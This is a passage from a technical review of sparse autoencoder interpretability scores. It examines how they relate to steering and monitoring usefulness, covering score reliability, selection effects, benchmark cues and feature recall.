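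The simulation results need some caution. Their reliability across draws was about zero, but the average score over all features also moved, from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another. Independent draws for about 240 features should give nearly equal averages. Something seems to have shifted all the scores in a draw together, which would lower the estimated reliability even if the features kept their order. The detection averages did not shift this way.

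The detection figures don't carry over exactly to the 90-SAE study either. van der Ben and colleagues drew ten example texts from a feature's top 100, whereas the SAEBench procedure always starts from the strongest peaks, so its scores should change less when it is repeated. Detection scores in their draws also varied little between features, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 in Pythia, and a narrow spread lowers reliability just as selection does. Taken at face value, a reliability of 0.18 would reduce a true correlation of 0.45 to an observed 0.19, before accounting for any noise in steering. A correlation near zero among single features is therefore weak evidence of a real divergence unless the study also reports how reliable its scores are.

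In the same experiments, van der Ben and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from SAE design and how much came from the pipeline: text collection, random draw, describing model and wording. Across two models and four scores, SAE design accounted for 3% or less of the variation in seven of the eight cases. The exception was detection in Apertus, where design accounted for 15% and text collection for 46%. Two papers that use different texts could therefore disagree about which design is easier to describe even if neither made a mistake.

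This matters less within one study. Wang and colleagues scored all 90 SAEs with the same procedure, and a choice of text that raises every score equally doesn't change tau. The comparison of designs covered only one sparsity setting per design, so it doesn't contradict their finding that sparser SAEs are easier to describe.

### High scores without reading the description

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested whether simple rules that ignore both the description and the text could do well on interpretability tests. In one such test, fuzzing, the judge sees texts with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, stores the results of many fuzzing tests.

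The software behind these tests marks the strongly active tokens in texts that activate the feature. In texts that don't activate it, the software marks a fixed number of tokens, which it calculates from all the active tokens in the first group, including weak ones. As a result, texts in the GPT-2 tests have an average of 3.6 marks if they don't activate the feature and 1.9 if they do. A rule that only counts marks reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of text) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges.

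Chen gave the rule one advantage by supplying the number of marks in the non-activating texts. A version without that information still reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the judges, but it had no clear lead on 27 tests from a Gemma model.

Repeated scoring can't expose a cue like this if it is present in every test, because it adds no variation that a reliability study could detect. The cue could raise all scores, and to the extent that judges rely on it, scores would depend less on the quality of the descriptions.

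Chen's evidence concerns the level of scores and does not show that published orderings of features are wrong. In one test, a commercial model scored 49 features on stored texts, where the peak activation is usually in the centre, and on new texts cut at random positions. The two rankings correlated at 0.73. Splitting each set of texts in half gave consistencies of 0.93 and 0.89. If we treat these as reliabilities, the attenuation formula gives a noise-free correlation of about 0.81, which leaves some room for real differences between the rankings. Removing the cue from the fuzzing tests changed one judge's accuracy by only 0.001 and changed the gap between two SAEs by 0.004, compared with a published gap of 0.03.

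However, the ranking test was not very sensitive. When Chen planted a position cue in half of the features, the test failed to flag it in all 200 trials, so such cues may still have affected some rankings.

The mark-counting rule does not apply to the scores in the 90-SAE study, because the SAEBench judge makes its predictions on unmarked windows. It could instead use the cruder shortcut of answering "none" every time.

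### Keeping the best of several sets

The winner's curse is the tendency for the highest of several noisy estimates to be too high. If 14 independent sets of features were equally good and each set's average had a standard error of 0.15, the highest average would exceed the true value by about 0.26. The sets in the 90-SAE study overlap heavily, because the best five features include the best four, so the inflation would be smaller.

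The usual protection is to choose features on one set of data and score them on another. Wang and colleagues do this for steering strength, but their paper doesn't describe a split for choosing the set of features. Unless the code contains a split that the paper leaves out, the same steering scores are used to choose the set and to score the SAE after selection.

An invented selector that ranks features at random shows how much this can matter. Take the earlier example of 100 features with an average steering score of 0.15, where 80 score 0 and the other 20 are spread evenly between 0.25 and 1.25. The sets include the single feature at the top of the ranking and the single feature at the bottom, which here are two random features. There is a 36% chance that at least one of them is above 0, and in those cases the better one averages 0.77. Otherwise the procedure can fall back on its sets of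 20, which average about 0.15. The kept score therefore averages at least

0.36 × 0.77 + 0.64 × 0.15 = 0.37

That is more than twice the starting average, even though the selector had no information about the features. It is also higher than the 0.328 that Wang and colleagues report after selection for Gemma-2-2B. If real steering scores are less uneven than these, random selection would inflate the average less, but an increase from 0.133 to 0.328 does not by itself show that Delta Token Confidence finds good features. The right comparison would be a random ranking put through the same procedure, which Wang and colleagues don't report.

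Some of this gain would remain if the same features were tested again with new prompts, because the features in the winning set may really steer well. But the procedure found them by looking at their steering scores, so none of the gain is due to the selector. If the same rule were used to pick a set in advance from a fresh sample of 100 features, the whole gain would vanish.

Some SAEs scored lower after selection, which doesn't fit this account. Wang and colleagues describe the gains of some designs as "mostly positive", and their chart for Gemma-2-9B extends well below zero. The best of 14 random sets would rarely score below the overall average. Either they compared fewer sets than the paper implies, or the features with extreme Delta Token Confidence were unusually bad in those SAEs.

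The comparison with the output score, the older selector, may also be uneven. Wang and colleagues used the same set size for both selectors, and the paper doesn't explain how they chose it. If they chose it because it suited Delta Token Confidence, they didn't give the output score the same benefit of using its best set, which would account for part of its lower result.

Inflation lowers the correlation with interpretability only if chance raises some SAEs' scores more than others. The procedure makes the inflation more uneven by favouring small sets of features. A single feature can score 1.2, but the average of a set of 20 almost never will, so the winning score will often be an average over very few features.

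### Could noise alone explain the fall?

Suppose that describable SAEs keep exactly the same true advantage after selection and that only the precision of the steering score changes. The interpretability scores are the same in both correlations, so their reliability cancels:

reliability after / reliability before = (correlation after / correlation before)²

The tau of 0.298 converts to a correlation of 0.451, and the tau of 0.082 converts to 0.129. The squared ratio of these correlations, (0.129/0.451)², is about 0.08. If noise alone produced the lower tau, the selected score would have only about 8% of the original score's reliability, which would make it almost pure noise.

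But the interval for the tau after selection extends up to 0.224, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.345. Reaching that correlation requires a ratio of only (0.345/0.451)², or about 58%.

| Reliability after selection, as a share of the original | Expected tau |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 |
| 58% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.21 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 8% | 0.08 |

The tau before selection is also uncertain. If its true value was 0.159, the lower end of its interval, a share of 27% would be enough to reach 0.082.

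The published numbers allow a rough guess at the share. Across the 90 SAEs, selection raised the steering score by 0.190 on average, with an interval from 0.145 to 0.234. The width of that interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.21 in the gains. The scores before selection were all fairly close together, so the scores after selection must have varied by a similar amount.

Sampling noise could produce much of that variation. If feature scores have a standard deviation of 0.33, as in the invented example, the standard error of the average is 0.19 for three random features, 0.15 for five and 0.10 for ten. With a spread of 0.21, the corresponding reliabilities are about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. The original averages over 100 features have a standard error of only 0.033, but the SAEs also differed less from one another. If their true averages had a standard deviation of 0.04, the original reliability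 was about 0.6.

On these assumptions, sets of three features would have about a third of the original reliability and an expected tau of 0.17. With 90 SAEs, a result of 0.082 would then be a little low but not surprising. Sets of ten would have lost no reliability, so noise would explain none of the fall. How much noise explains depends mostly on the size of the winning sets, which Wang and colleagues don't report. Because the procedure tends to select small sets, noise likely accounts for a substantial part of the fall, though probably not all of it.

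There is also some evidence that sparse SAEs lose their advantage after selection. Noise alone should shrink all correlations by roughly the same factor, but tau fell to about 60% of its original value among pairs of SAEs with the same sparsity target, and to only a quarter among pairs with different targets. Sparse SAEs losing their advantage would explain this difference, but the values for same-target pairs are too uncertain to rule out noise as the only cause.

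### Why percentage gains mislead

In their October 2025 preprint, Wang and colleagues concluded that the gap between interpretability and utility widens after selection. They based this on the tau of −0.069 between interpretability and percentage gain. But a gain compares two scores, and interpretability can predict both of them well without predicting the gain.

Writing the gain as a fraction, so that 150% is 1.5, makes the reason clear:

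1 + gain = selected score / base score

log(1 + gain) = log(selected score) − log(base score)

Taking a logarithm doesn't change the order of the gains, so tau is the same for log(1 + gain) as for the gain. The covariance of interpretability with log(1 + gain) is its covariance with the log selected score minus its covariance with the log base score. If interpretability predicts both scores equally well and the two logs have the same spread, the covariances cancel and the correlation with gain is zero.

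Four invented SAEs show the same thing without logarithms.

| SAE | Interpretability | Base score | Selected score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 150% |
| B | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 200% |
| C | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 100% |
| D | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 175% |

The more interpretable SAE in each pair steers better both before and after selection, so tau is 1 in both cases. For the gain, three of the six pairs have the same order as interpretability and three have the opposite order, so tau is 0. Someone choosing by interpretability would pick D, which steers best with or without feature selection, but they would think the score was useless if they saw only its correlation with gain.

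Noise makes percentage gain a worse measure, because a base score that is too low by chance inflates the gain. And if selection makes the selected score noisier, interpretability will correlate less with that score than with the base score, which pushes its correlation with gain below zero.

The full formula for the correlation with log(1 + gain) is

(r_selected × s_selected − r_base × s_base) / s_gain

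where each r is interpretability's correlation with the log of that score and each s is a standard deviation of logs. As above, the correlations are about 0.13 after selection and 0.45 before. Wang and colleagues don't report the standard deviations, but 0.6 for the selected score and 0.3 for the base score would be in line with the spreads estimated above. If the two logs have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, s_gain is 0.61, and the result is

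(0.13 × 0.6 − 0.45 × 0.3) / 0.61 = −0.09

This converts to a tau of −0.06, close to the −0.069 in the preprint. We would therefore expect a negative sign if a positive correlation had weakened, so the sign is not evidence that describable SAEs steer worse after selection.

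## Evidence that describable and steerable features really differ

Interpretability and steering scores could also diverge even without sampling effects or noise, because interpretability scores measure how well we can describe what activates a feature, while steering scores measure how the feature affects the model's output.

The interpretability score depends on the encoder row, which determines the texts that activate the feature, and the output direction v plays no part in it. Steering uses only v. For a small push, the log-probability of a given next token changes by about

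α m (v · g)

where α m is the size of the push and g is the gradient, a list of how quickly that log-probability rises as each number in the activity increases. If v is at right angles to g, the push has almost no effect on that token, however accurately the encoder detects its concept. The gradient reflects everything the later layers do with the activity, and the interpretability test never measures it.

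Guo and colleagues give a minimal example. Suppose the activity consists of two numbers that are equal in every text the model reads, and the later layers use only the second. A feature that reads the first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing that number alone doesn't affect the output. Training an SAE makes such cases less likely because it links the two halves of a feature, but the reconstruction error counts every direction equally, whether or not the later layers use it.

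The two scores can therefore come apart, but how far they do is a matter for experiments.

### Input and output scores

Arad and colleagues designed their input and output scores around this distinction. Both scores use the 20 tokens that a feature's output direction most directly promotes. The logit lens finds these tokens by multiplying the direction by the model's final vocabulary matrix, skipping the layers in between. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are among these 20.

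For the output score, the model reads "In my experience," once normally and once with the feature strongly amplified. Each time, one takes the token on the list that the model ranks highest, with rank r and probability p, and calculates

P = (1 − r / vocabulary size) × p

output score = P (amplified) − P (normal)

Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is above 0.99 for any token in the top 2,000. The listed tokens also have almost no probability after a neutral phrase before amplification. The output score is therefore close to the probability of the most likely listed token after amplification.

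In layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, a feature for the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately has no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". Some features with high scores on both measures behave similarly. One has "contact" as its top token, but when Arad and colleagues amplified it, the model kept writing "lenses". Features with higher input scores tended to produce words that often occur alongside their top token. Such features do steer the model, but a judge looking for the word they detect would give the text a low concept rating.

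Few of the 6,800 features that Arad and colleagues scored were high on both measures. But high input scores occur mostly in early layers and high output scores in late ones, so pooling the layers could produce much of this pattern. In the invented example below, the groups of layers are the same size, and the two scores are unrelated within each group.

| Layers | High input score | High output score | Both high |
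|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Middle | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Late | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| All | 32% | 25% | 2.7% |

If the scores were unrelated, 7.9% of the features in the last row would be expected to score high on both (32% × 25%). The actual figure is 2.7%, which someone who saw only that row might take as a sign of a trade-off. Arad and colleagues don't report how often features score high on both within a layer, so the size of this effect in their data is unknown.

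The definitions also make it hard for a late-layer feature to score high on both measures. Such a feature often activates on the word before the one it promotes, and text seldom repeats a word immediately, so the tokens that activate the feature will rarely be on its list of promoted tokens. That few features score high on both measures is therefore weak evidence that describable features steer badly.

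### Filtering by output score

There is better evidence that output scores predict steering, although the first success measure Arad and colleagues used was partly circular. Layer depth also explains some of the gain on that measure. In late layers, the steered text contained about 0.8 listed tokens on average before any filtering by output score.

The second test used AxBench and analyzed each layer separately, so differences in depth could not affect the result. The table gives the average steering score in instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

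| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The strictest filter multiplied Arad and colleagues' own average score for unfiltered features by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The two- to threefold gain they describe is relative to the lower scores that Wu and colleagues had published for unfiltered features. Arad and colleagues don't report how many features passed the filter. Layer 20 is in the middle of the model, where output scores are usually low, so the figure of 0.546 may come from few features.

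This result is partly evidence that describable and steerable features overlap, although it is sometimes taken to mean that they are two separate groups. The AxBench descriptions come from the texts that activate each feature. If the features with high output scores pushed the model towards something unrelated to those texts, the judge would have given them low concept ratings, and the filter would not have helped. At least some of the best steering features must therefore push the model roughly towards the concepts in their descriptions.

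### Steering with the most interpretable features

Wang and colleagues tested the relation between interpretability and steering more directly. In each SAE, they kept only the 10% of features with the highest interpretability scores and measured how well these features steered the model.

| Model | All features | Most interpretable 10% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.087 | −35% |
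| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.189 | +10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.115 | −19% |

The paper's prose leaves out the minus signs, but its chart shows that both Gemma scores fell.

Range restriction does not affect this test. It distorts correlations calculated within a selected group, whereas Wang and colleagues compared the group's average steering score with the average for all features. They selected features by interpretability, and steering scores had no influence on which ones they kept. The winner's curse therefore doesn't apply either, and the group's average steering score is a fair estimate for features with interpretability scores that high.

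The changes also give a rough estimate of the correlation between the two scores across individual features. The earlier formula for how much keeping the top 10% of features raises the average steering score applies here, with features selected by interpretability score.

If the standard deviation were 0.33, as in the earlier invented example, a correlation of 0.45 would have raised the average in Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to about 0.39. The average instead fell to 0.087, which implies a correlation of about −0.08. The same calculation gives 0.03 for Qwen-2.5-3B and −0.05 for Gemma-2-9B. Within a typical SAE, the two scores seem to have been almost unrelated even before anyone filtered features by their effect on the output. The modest correlation across the averages of the 90 SAEs is compatible with this.

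If so, the question of why the correlation disappears among effective features is partly misplaced, at least for individual features, because there was no correlation for selection to remove.

Ties at the top of the interpretability scale weaken the test somewhat. If 30 of an SAE's 100 features score exactly 1.00, a rule that keeps ten must choose among them arbitrarily, so those ten represent the top 30% of features rather than the top 10%. The factor of 1.755 in the formula then drops to 1.16, and a correlation of 0.45 would have raised the average in Gemma-2-2B to about 0.31. Ties can therefore shrink a gain, but they can't turn a substantial gain into a loss unless the tie-breaking rule happens to favour features that steer badly.

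Noise also lowers the measured correlation. With the reliability measured in Pythia-160M, it would reduce a true correlation of 0.45 to 0.19, but the average should still have risen to about 0.24. These results could be hiding a weak positive correlation, but probably not a strong one.

The evidence for a negative relation is weaker. If Wang and colleagues kept ten features per SAE, each model's average covers 300 features and has a standard error of about 0.02, again assuming a standard deviation of 0.33. The decline in Gemma-2-2B is more than twice the standard error, and all five SAE designs contributed to it. The changes in the other two models could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of the gain in Qwen-2.5-3B came from one design, ReLU, which rose from 0.183 to 0.269.

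The relation between interpretability and steering may also be nonlinear. If features with good but imperfect descriptions steer best, and those with perfect scores mostly detect single words, the top 10% would steer poorly even though higher scores go with better steering lower down the scale. The input features that Arad and colleagues found make this plausible, but nobody has tested it.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the two scores for every feature, though this is weaker evidence than the comparison of averages. Highly interpretable features covered the full range of steering scores, and the top quarter for steering covered almost the full range of interpretability scores. The paper concludes that the two are "nearly orthogonal at the feature level", but it gives no correlation coefficient, and correlated scores can also scatter widely. If the scores were normally distributed with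 a correlation of 0.45, about a fifth of the most interpretable 10% of features would still steer worse than the median feature.

The chart of averages also compares the interpretability filter with Delta Token Confidence, but the comparison is uneven because only the Delta Token Confidence result uses the best of several sets.

### Clear but inert, vague but effective

Wang and colleagues picked four features to illustrate the divergence. Two have perfect interpretability scores but steering scores near zero, and two show the opposite pattern. The feature for the symbol pi is a convincing example of one that is clear but has no visible effect on the text.

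The other clear feature, from Qwen-2.5-3B, is described as "terms related to differentiation in mathematical contexts". When Wang and colleagues amplified it, the model wrote "I heard that it is Math and Science". The text doesn't mention differentiation, so a low concept rating is fair, but the feature apparently pushed the model towards mathematics. It might have scored well with the description "mathematics".

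One of the two vague features has the description "numerical values related to comparisons" and an interpretability score of 0.50. Amplifying it produced a sentence full of comparisons between numbers, including "larger than twice the actual". The description fits the steered text well, so "hard to explain" may be the wrong label. The score is far below the 0.71 baseline for selective features, probably because the feature is active on a lot of ordinary text or because the judge marked too many windows as activating. The feature about actions or processes, which scored 0.57, may have the same problem.

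These examples point to a measurement problem that could produce a negative correlation by itself. A narrow description, such as one naming a single symbol, makes it easier to predict which windows activate the feature, but it makes the steering test harder to pass, because only that symbol counts. A broad description does the reverse. Two features could therefore change the model's text equally strongly and still get opposite results on the two tests. Descriptions that are simply wrong push the correlation in the positive direction. Which effect is larger depends on how many descriptions are narrow and how many are wrong, and nobody has measured either.

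### A predictor that survives filtering

Filtering features by their effect on the output does not always destroy correlations. In *Look Before You Steer*, the features had already passed filters for activity on the task and effect on the output, yet the geometry of their output directions still predicted how hard they were to steer. A correlation between interpretability and usefulness that vanishes after such filtering can therefore be evidence about interpretability in particular.

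A feature's difficulty was the smallest steering strength that raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 prompts. The main predictor was neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's output direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours in the SAE. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.) One can calculate neighbour density from the SAE's weights without running the model. The table shows Spearman correlations, which are Pearson correlations between ranks, for features that reached the ten-point threshold at some strength. A negative correlation means that features with higher neighbour density need less steering strength.

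| Model and layer | Features | Density and required strength |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 88 | −0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 73 | −0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 73 | −0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 54 | −0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 300 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 300 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 98 | about 0 |

The proposed mechanism is that steering one feature also pushes along the directions of its neighbours, which add to the effect when they also promote refusal. If two directions have a cosine similarity of c, pushing along one by α also pushes along the other by about α × c. Consistent with this, the features that were easy to steer had neighbours about 3.4 times as well aligned with the average direction of the selected features.

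The strongest correlation, −0.546, has a 95% interval of roughly −0.69 to −0.36, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, though it is the most extreme of several results. The relation is useful mainly for ranking. A regression on density and two similar measures explained almost none of the variation in the required strength, partly because the experiment tested only eight positive strengths.

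It is less clear how far this carries over to the 90 SAEs. The second filter was lenient (all 300 features in Llama-3.1-8B passed it), whereas Wang and colleagues kept only a handful of features per SAE. Refusal was the only behaviour tested, and the keyword-based classifier missed about 42% of refusals. Dropping the features that never reached the threshold also made some correlations look stronger. With those features included, the correlation at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B was −0.22. Density was better at ranking the responsive features by difficulty than at predicting which features would respond at all.

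Even so, the study shows that a predictor can stay substantially correlated with what it predicts after filtering for effectiveness. If interpretability scores predicted nothing after the same filtering, the filtering alone would be a weak explanation.

### Choosing features by their activations

Like interpretability scores, other activation-based measures also predict the effects of interventions poorly. Researchers often look for useful features by comparing activations on two kinds of text or by correlating activations with the model's answers. Guo and colleagues tested how well such statistics predict the effect of changing a feature, using four model-SAE pairs and eleven tasks, such as recalling capitals and simple addition.

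For each feature, they fitted a regression of the correct answer's log-probability on the feature's score at the last token, and compared its predictions with those of the gradient formula. The effects predicted by the gradient were typically only 3% to 5% as large as those predicted by the regression, and small steering steps matched the gradient almost exactly. When they removed a feature entirely, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases with any effect, compared with only 17% to 35% for the regression. The regression can do worse than guessing because a prediction of zero counted as wrong, and it predicts zero for any feature that is inactive at the last token, even if the feature affects the answer from an earlier position.

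This changes which features one would pick. In 28 comparisons among preselected features, the gradient identified the one with the strongest steering effect 16 times. The statistic originally used to find the features did so three times, and the regression once. Guo and colleagues added this comparison after seeing their main results. The gradient also became unreliable at very large steering strengths. They prove that activation statistics don't determine an intervention's effect, but the two could still be correlated.

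Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, examined methods that steer with many features. These methods rank features by a statistic, such as the difference in average activation between toxic and harmless text, and combine the top k. Adding features improved performance at first, but then it levelled off or declined. Liu and colleagues also kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with random draws from around ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 random combinations beat the original top 100. That alone is weak evidence against the ranking, because a few of 32 noisy results would probably beat the top 100 even if the ranking were sound.

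In their other, more informative experiment, they replaced some of the lower-ranked features with features whose output directions were similar to those of the top ones. Success rates rose in all 24 comparisons on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, by an average of 1.4 percentage points. Adding random features instead did not help. With one ranking method, the success rate at making Gemma-2-2B less toxic was 68.6% originally, 67.0% with random features and 70.2% with similar ones. The gains are small, but they fit the finding that crowded features are easier to steer. A concept's influence on the output may be spread over several similar directions, which no score for a single feature can capture.

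A feature for discussions of values in relationships had a neighbour for programming errors, with a cosine similarity of 0.44. A feature for strong frustration or anger had a neighbour for profanity, with a similarity of only 0.20. In these few examples, features with similar descriptions did not have especially similar output directions.

### Labels that do predict steering

The strongest evidence against a sharp divide comes from Jørgensen and Hansen. Like Wang and colleagues, they selected features by how well they detect something and then measured how well those features steer, but their results were much better.

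In the posts from eleven forums, a feature counted as detecting a tag such as "baseball" in a post if it was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. Each pair of feature and tag received an F1 score, adjusted for how common the tag was. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detected posts that have the tag) and recall (the share of tagged posts that the feature detects).

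Jørgensen and Hansen's additional filter on the output score mattered little. Without it, features chosen only for how well they detect a tag steered almost as well. Simpler labels don't fully explain this success, because the selected features still steered better than random ones when the researchers went back to the original Neuronpedia descriptions. They had tuned their procedure using concept ratings in layer 32, which could have inflated the results there, but it also worked in layer 17, which they had left out of the tuning.

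Selecting good detectors helped here but not in the 90 SAEs, and one likely reason is the kind of concept. A tag describes the topic of a whole post, and the method favours features that stay active throughout it. SAEBench uses windows of 21 tokens, and a feature that responds to one symbol can get a perfect score. A feature that tracks a topic probably influences many of the words that follow, while a feature for a symbol may only record that the symbol has just appeared. Jørgensen and Hansen also required each tag to occur at least 50 times, which favours popular topics, and thousands of posts give a finer measure of detection than 14 windows. Their experiment changes all of these things at once, so it can't show which one matters.

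This makes it unlikely that describable and steerable features generally differ. They may differ only on a particular test that rewards accurate detection of small patterns.

### Descriptions based on a feature's output

A defender of interpretability could reply that the steering test uses the wrong descriptions, and that descriptions based on a feature's output might predict steering much better.

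The reply has some support. Arad and colleagues cite Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), who suggest that descriptions should cover both a feature's activations and its effect on the output. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues compared SAEs with logit-lens methods, in which every feature is a token in the vocabulary and so needs no written description. The logit-lens methods steered better than SAEs for simple, concrete concepts. Bhalla and colleagues think errors in labelling SAE features are a likely reason.

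A better description could help with the feature for "primary", which is named for the word that activates it and fails to steer toward that word. Strong amplification produces the word "school" instead, though not in a usable sentence, so the feature could be described by its output as a feature for "school". The differentiation feature might similarly be redescribed as a feature for mathematics. But the feature for pi had no visible effect in the published example, and no description can make an inert feature steer. A better description therefore helps only with features that change the text in an unexpected way, and the published steering scores don't separate these from features that do nothing, because both get low concept ratings.

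Output-based descriptions also predict steering partly because both come from amplifying the feature. If a researcher amplifies a feature, describes the output and then gets the same output by amplifying it again, this shows that the effect is repeatable, but not that the feature represents that concept when the model reads ordinary text. Arad and colleagues cite a related finding by Paulo and colleagues (2024) that the quality of activation-based descriptions correlates weakly and negatively with features' causal role. A fair test of the reply would need output-based descriptions written from one set of prompts and steering scores from another, and no published study of the 90 SAEs seems to have tried this.

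## Interpretability scores and usefulness for monitoring

Monitoring, unlike steering, depends only on how well a feature detects its concept. This is close to what the interpretability score measures, so there is more reason to expect the score to correlate positively with usefulness for monitoring than with usefulness for steering.

The interpretability test, however, checks whether the description fits windows that activate the feature, while a monitoring test checks whether the feature activates on texts that contain the concept. A good monitor needs high recall, which means catching nearly every case, including rare and disguised ones, and it must raise few false alarms.

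### Scoring 13 out of 14 while missing half the cases

Suppose a company wants to detect bank account numbers in a chatbot's output and finds a feature described as "bank account numbers". Out of 100,000 windows of text, 100 contain an account number. The feature activates on the 50 windows where the number is an unbroken string of digits and misses the 50 where it contains spaces or is spelled out in words. It also activates weakly on 100 windows with other long numbers, such as order numbers.

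| Windows in the interpretability test | Number | Judge correct |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations, both account numbers | 2 | 2 |
| Weaker activations, one account number and one order number | 2 | 1 |
| Random text | 10 | 10 |

The score is 13/14, or 0.93. As a monitor, the feature has 50% recall. Its precision is 33%, because only 50 of its 150 activations are real cases.

An account number that the feature misses can enter the interpretability test only as one of the ten random windows, which has about a 0.5% chance of happening. A feature that caught all 100 account numbers would therefore get almost the same interpretability score. The feature in the example scores about 0.75 on the measure of monitoring usefulness introduced earlier, usually known as AUROC. Half of the account numbers activate the feature and score higher than nearly all other text. The other half leave it at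 zero, so they usually tie with the other text, and each tie counts as half a win.

Ten random windows are also too few to estimate a feature's false alarm rate well. Even if the feature is inactive on all ten, the rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Monitors need much lower rates. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets the threshold of its harmful-prompt detector to allow false alarms on at most 5% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, this threshold could still produce about 50 false alarms for every harmful prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen accounted for this problem by calculating F1 as if only one post in 1,000 had the tag. For a tag that is on 5% of posts, each false alarm then counts about 53 times.

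False alarms can be hard to predict from a feature's description. Ronge and colleagues found a coffee feature that also activates on coffins, and had difficulty telling apart features with similar themes. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found that strong activations fit descriptions better than weak ones, so raising the activation threshold often reduces false alarms. But a higher threshold cannot improve recall and may lower it, and no threshold above zero will catch cases in which the feature is inactive.

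The choice of examples for the description also matters. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) report in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that descriptions based on the strongest activations are better at ruling out non-activating text but less accurate for weaker activations. SAEBench uses a mix of examples with strong and weaker activations.

### Recall on texts like a feature's own examples

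In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) report the closest published measurement of how interpretability relates to recall. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activate the feature, without a description of it, and asked for ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it, which is an estimate of recall.

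Across 2,061 features of a very large SAE for Gemma-2-2B, sensitivity correlated at 0.24 with the SAEBench interpretability score. Of the 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 activated on a fifth or fewer. Features like the one for account numbers were therefore a small minority. To check that the missed texts resembled the original examples, annotators rated 62 of them without knowing where they came from. They judged 79% indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

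The sensitivities probably overstate recall in practice, because the new texts imitate cases the feature already catches. Someone trying to evade a monitor would write text unlike those cases.

The correlation of 0.24, however, may understate the relationship between the two scores. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 features and dropped nearly four fifths of them. One rule required at least 90% of a feature's own examples to still activate it after shortening, which removes many features with poor recall and narrows the range. Both scores are also noisy, since one is based on ten texts and the other on 14 windows. If their reliabilities were 0.7 and 0.4, a correlation of 0.24 would correspond to about 0.45 without noise.

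Choices in building an SAE can raise interpretability while lowering recall. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretability scores generally rise as SAEs get more features, but absorption, in which other features take over some of a feature's cases, gets worse for almost every design. Tian and colleagues found average sensitivities of 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features, but only 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. They had filtered the larger SAEs more heavily, which should have raised their average, so the true gap may be wider. Greater sparsity (a lower L0) also often makes features easier to describe, but it increases absorption and lowers sensitivity.

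An engineer who chose the SAE with the highest average interpretability score could therefore get features that miss more cases, even if the easier-to-describe features within each SAE are better detectors. This divergence between interpretability and usefulness would be real, because it doesn't depend on selecting features. Neither study reports the correlation across SAEs, so its size is unknown.

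A monitor also can't detect information that the SAE has lost. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that small SAEs whose features each stick more closely to a single concept tend to be less complete (correlation −0.66), and it links completeness to accurate reconstruction.

### Finding a feature for a given concept

Tian and colleagues started from features, but someone building a monitor starts from a concept and has to find a feature that detects it. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues took concepts from published feature descriptions and tested several detectors on texts with and without each concept. Some of the texts without the concept resembled it.

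| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Feature with the matching description | 0.695 |
| Feature that did best on labelled training texts | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 |

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's activity, with weights learned from labelled texts. The difference-in-means method measures how far the model's activity lies along the line from its average on texts without the concept to its average on texts with it.

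The feature with the matching description detected the concept poorly. A feature that caught only 39% of cases, with no false alarms, would get an AUROC of 0.695. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which uses the same kind of detector as a baseline, calls this an "oracle" setting for the SAE because the feature to look at is already known. But in AxBench, another feature often detected the concept much better.

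Descriptions that are broader than their features could explain much of this. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a feature that Neuronpedia describes as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that description did not activate the feature at all, because it responds to the programming language Dart. Another feature's description was "third-person singular verbs", but the feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Tian and colleagues noticed the same problem in early experiments, where adding a description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

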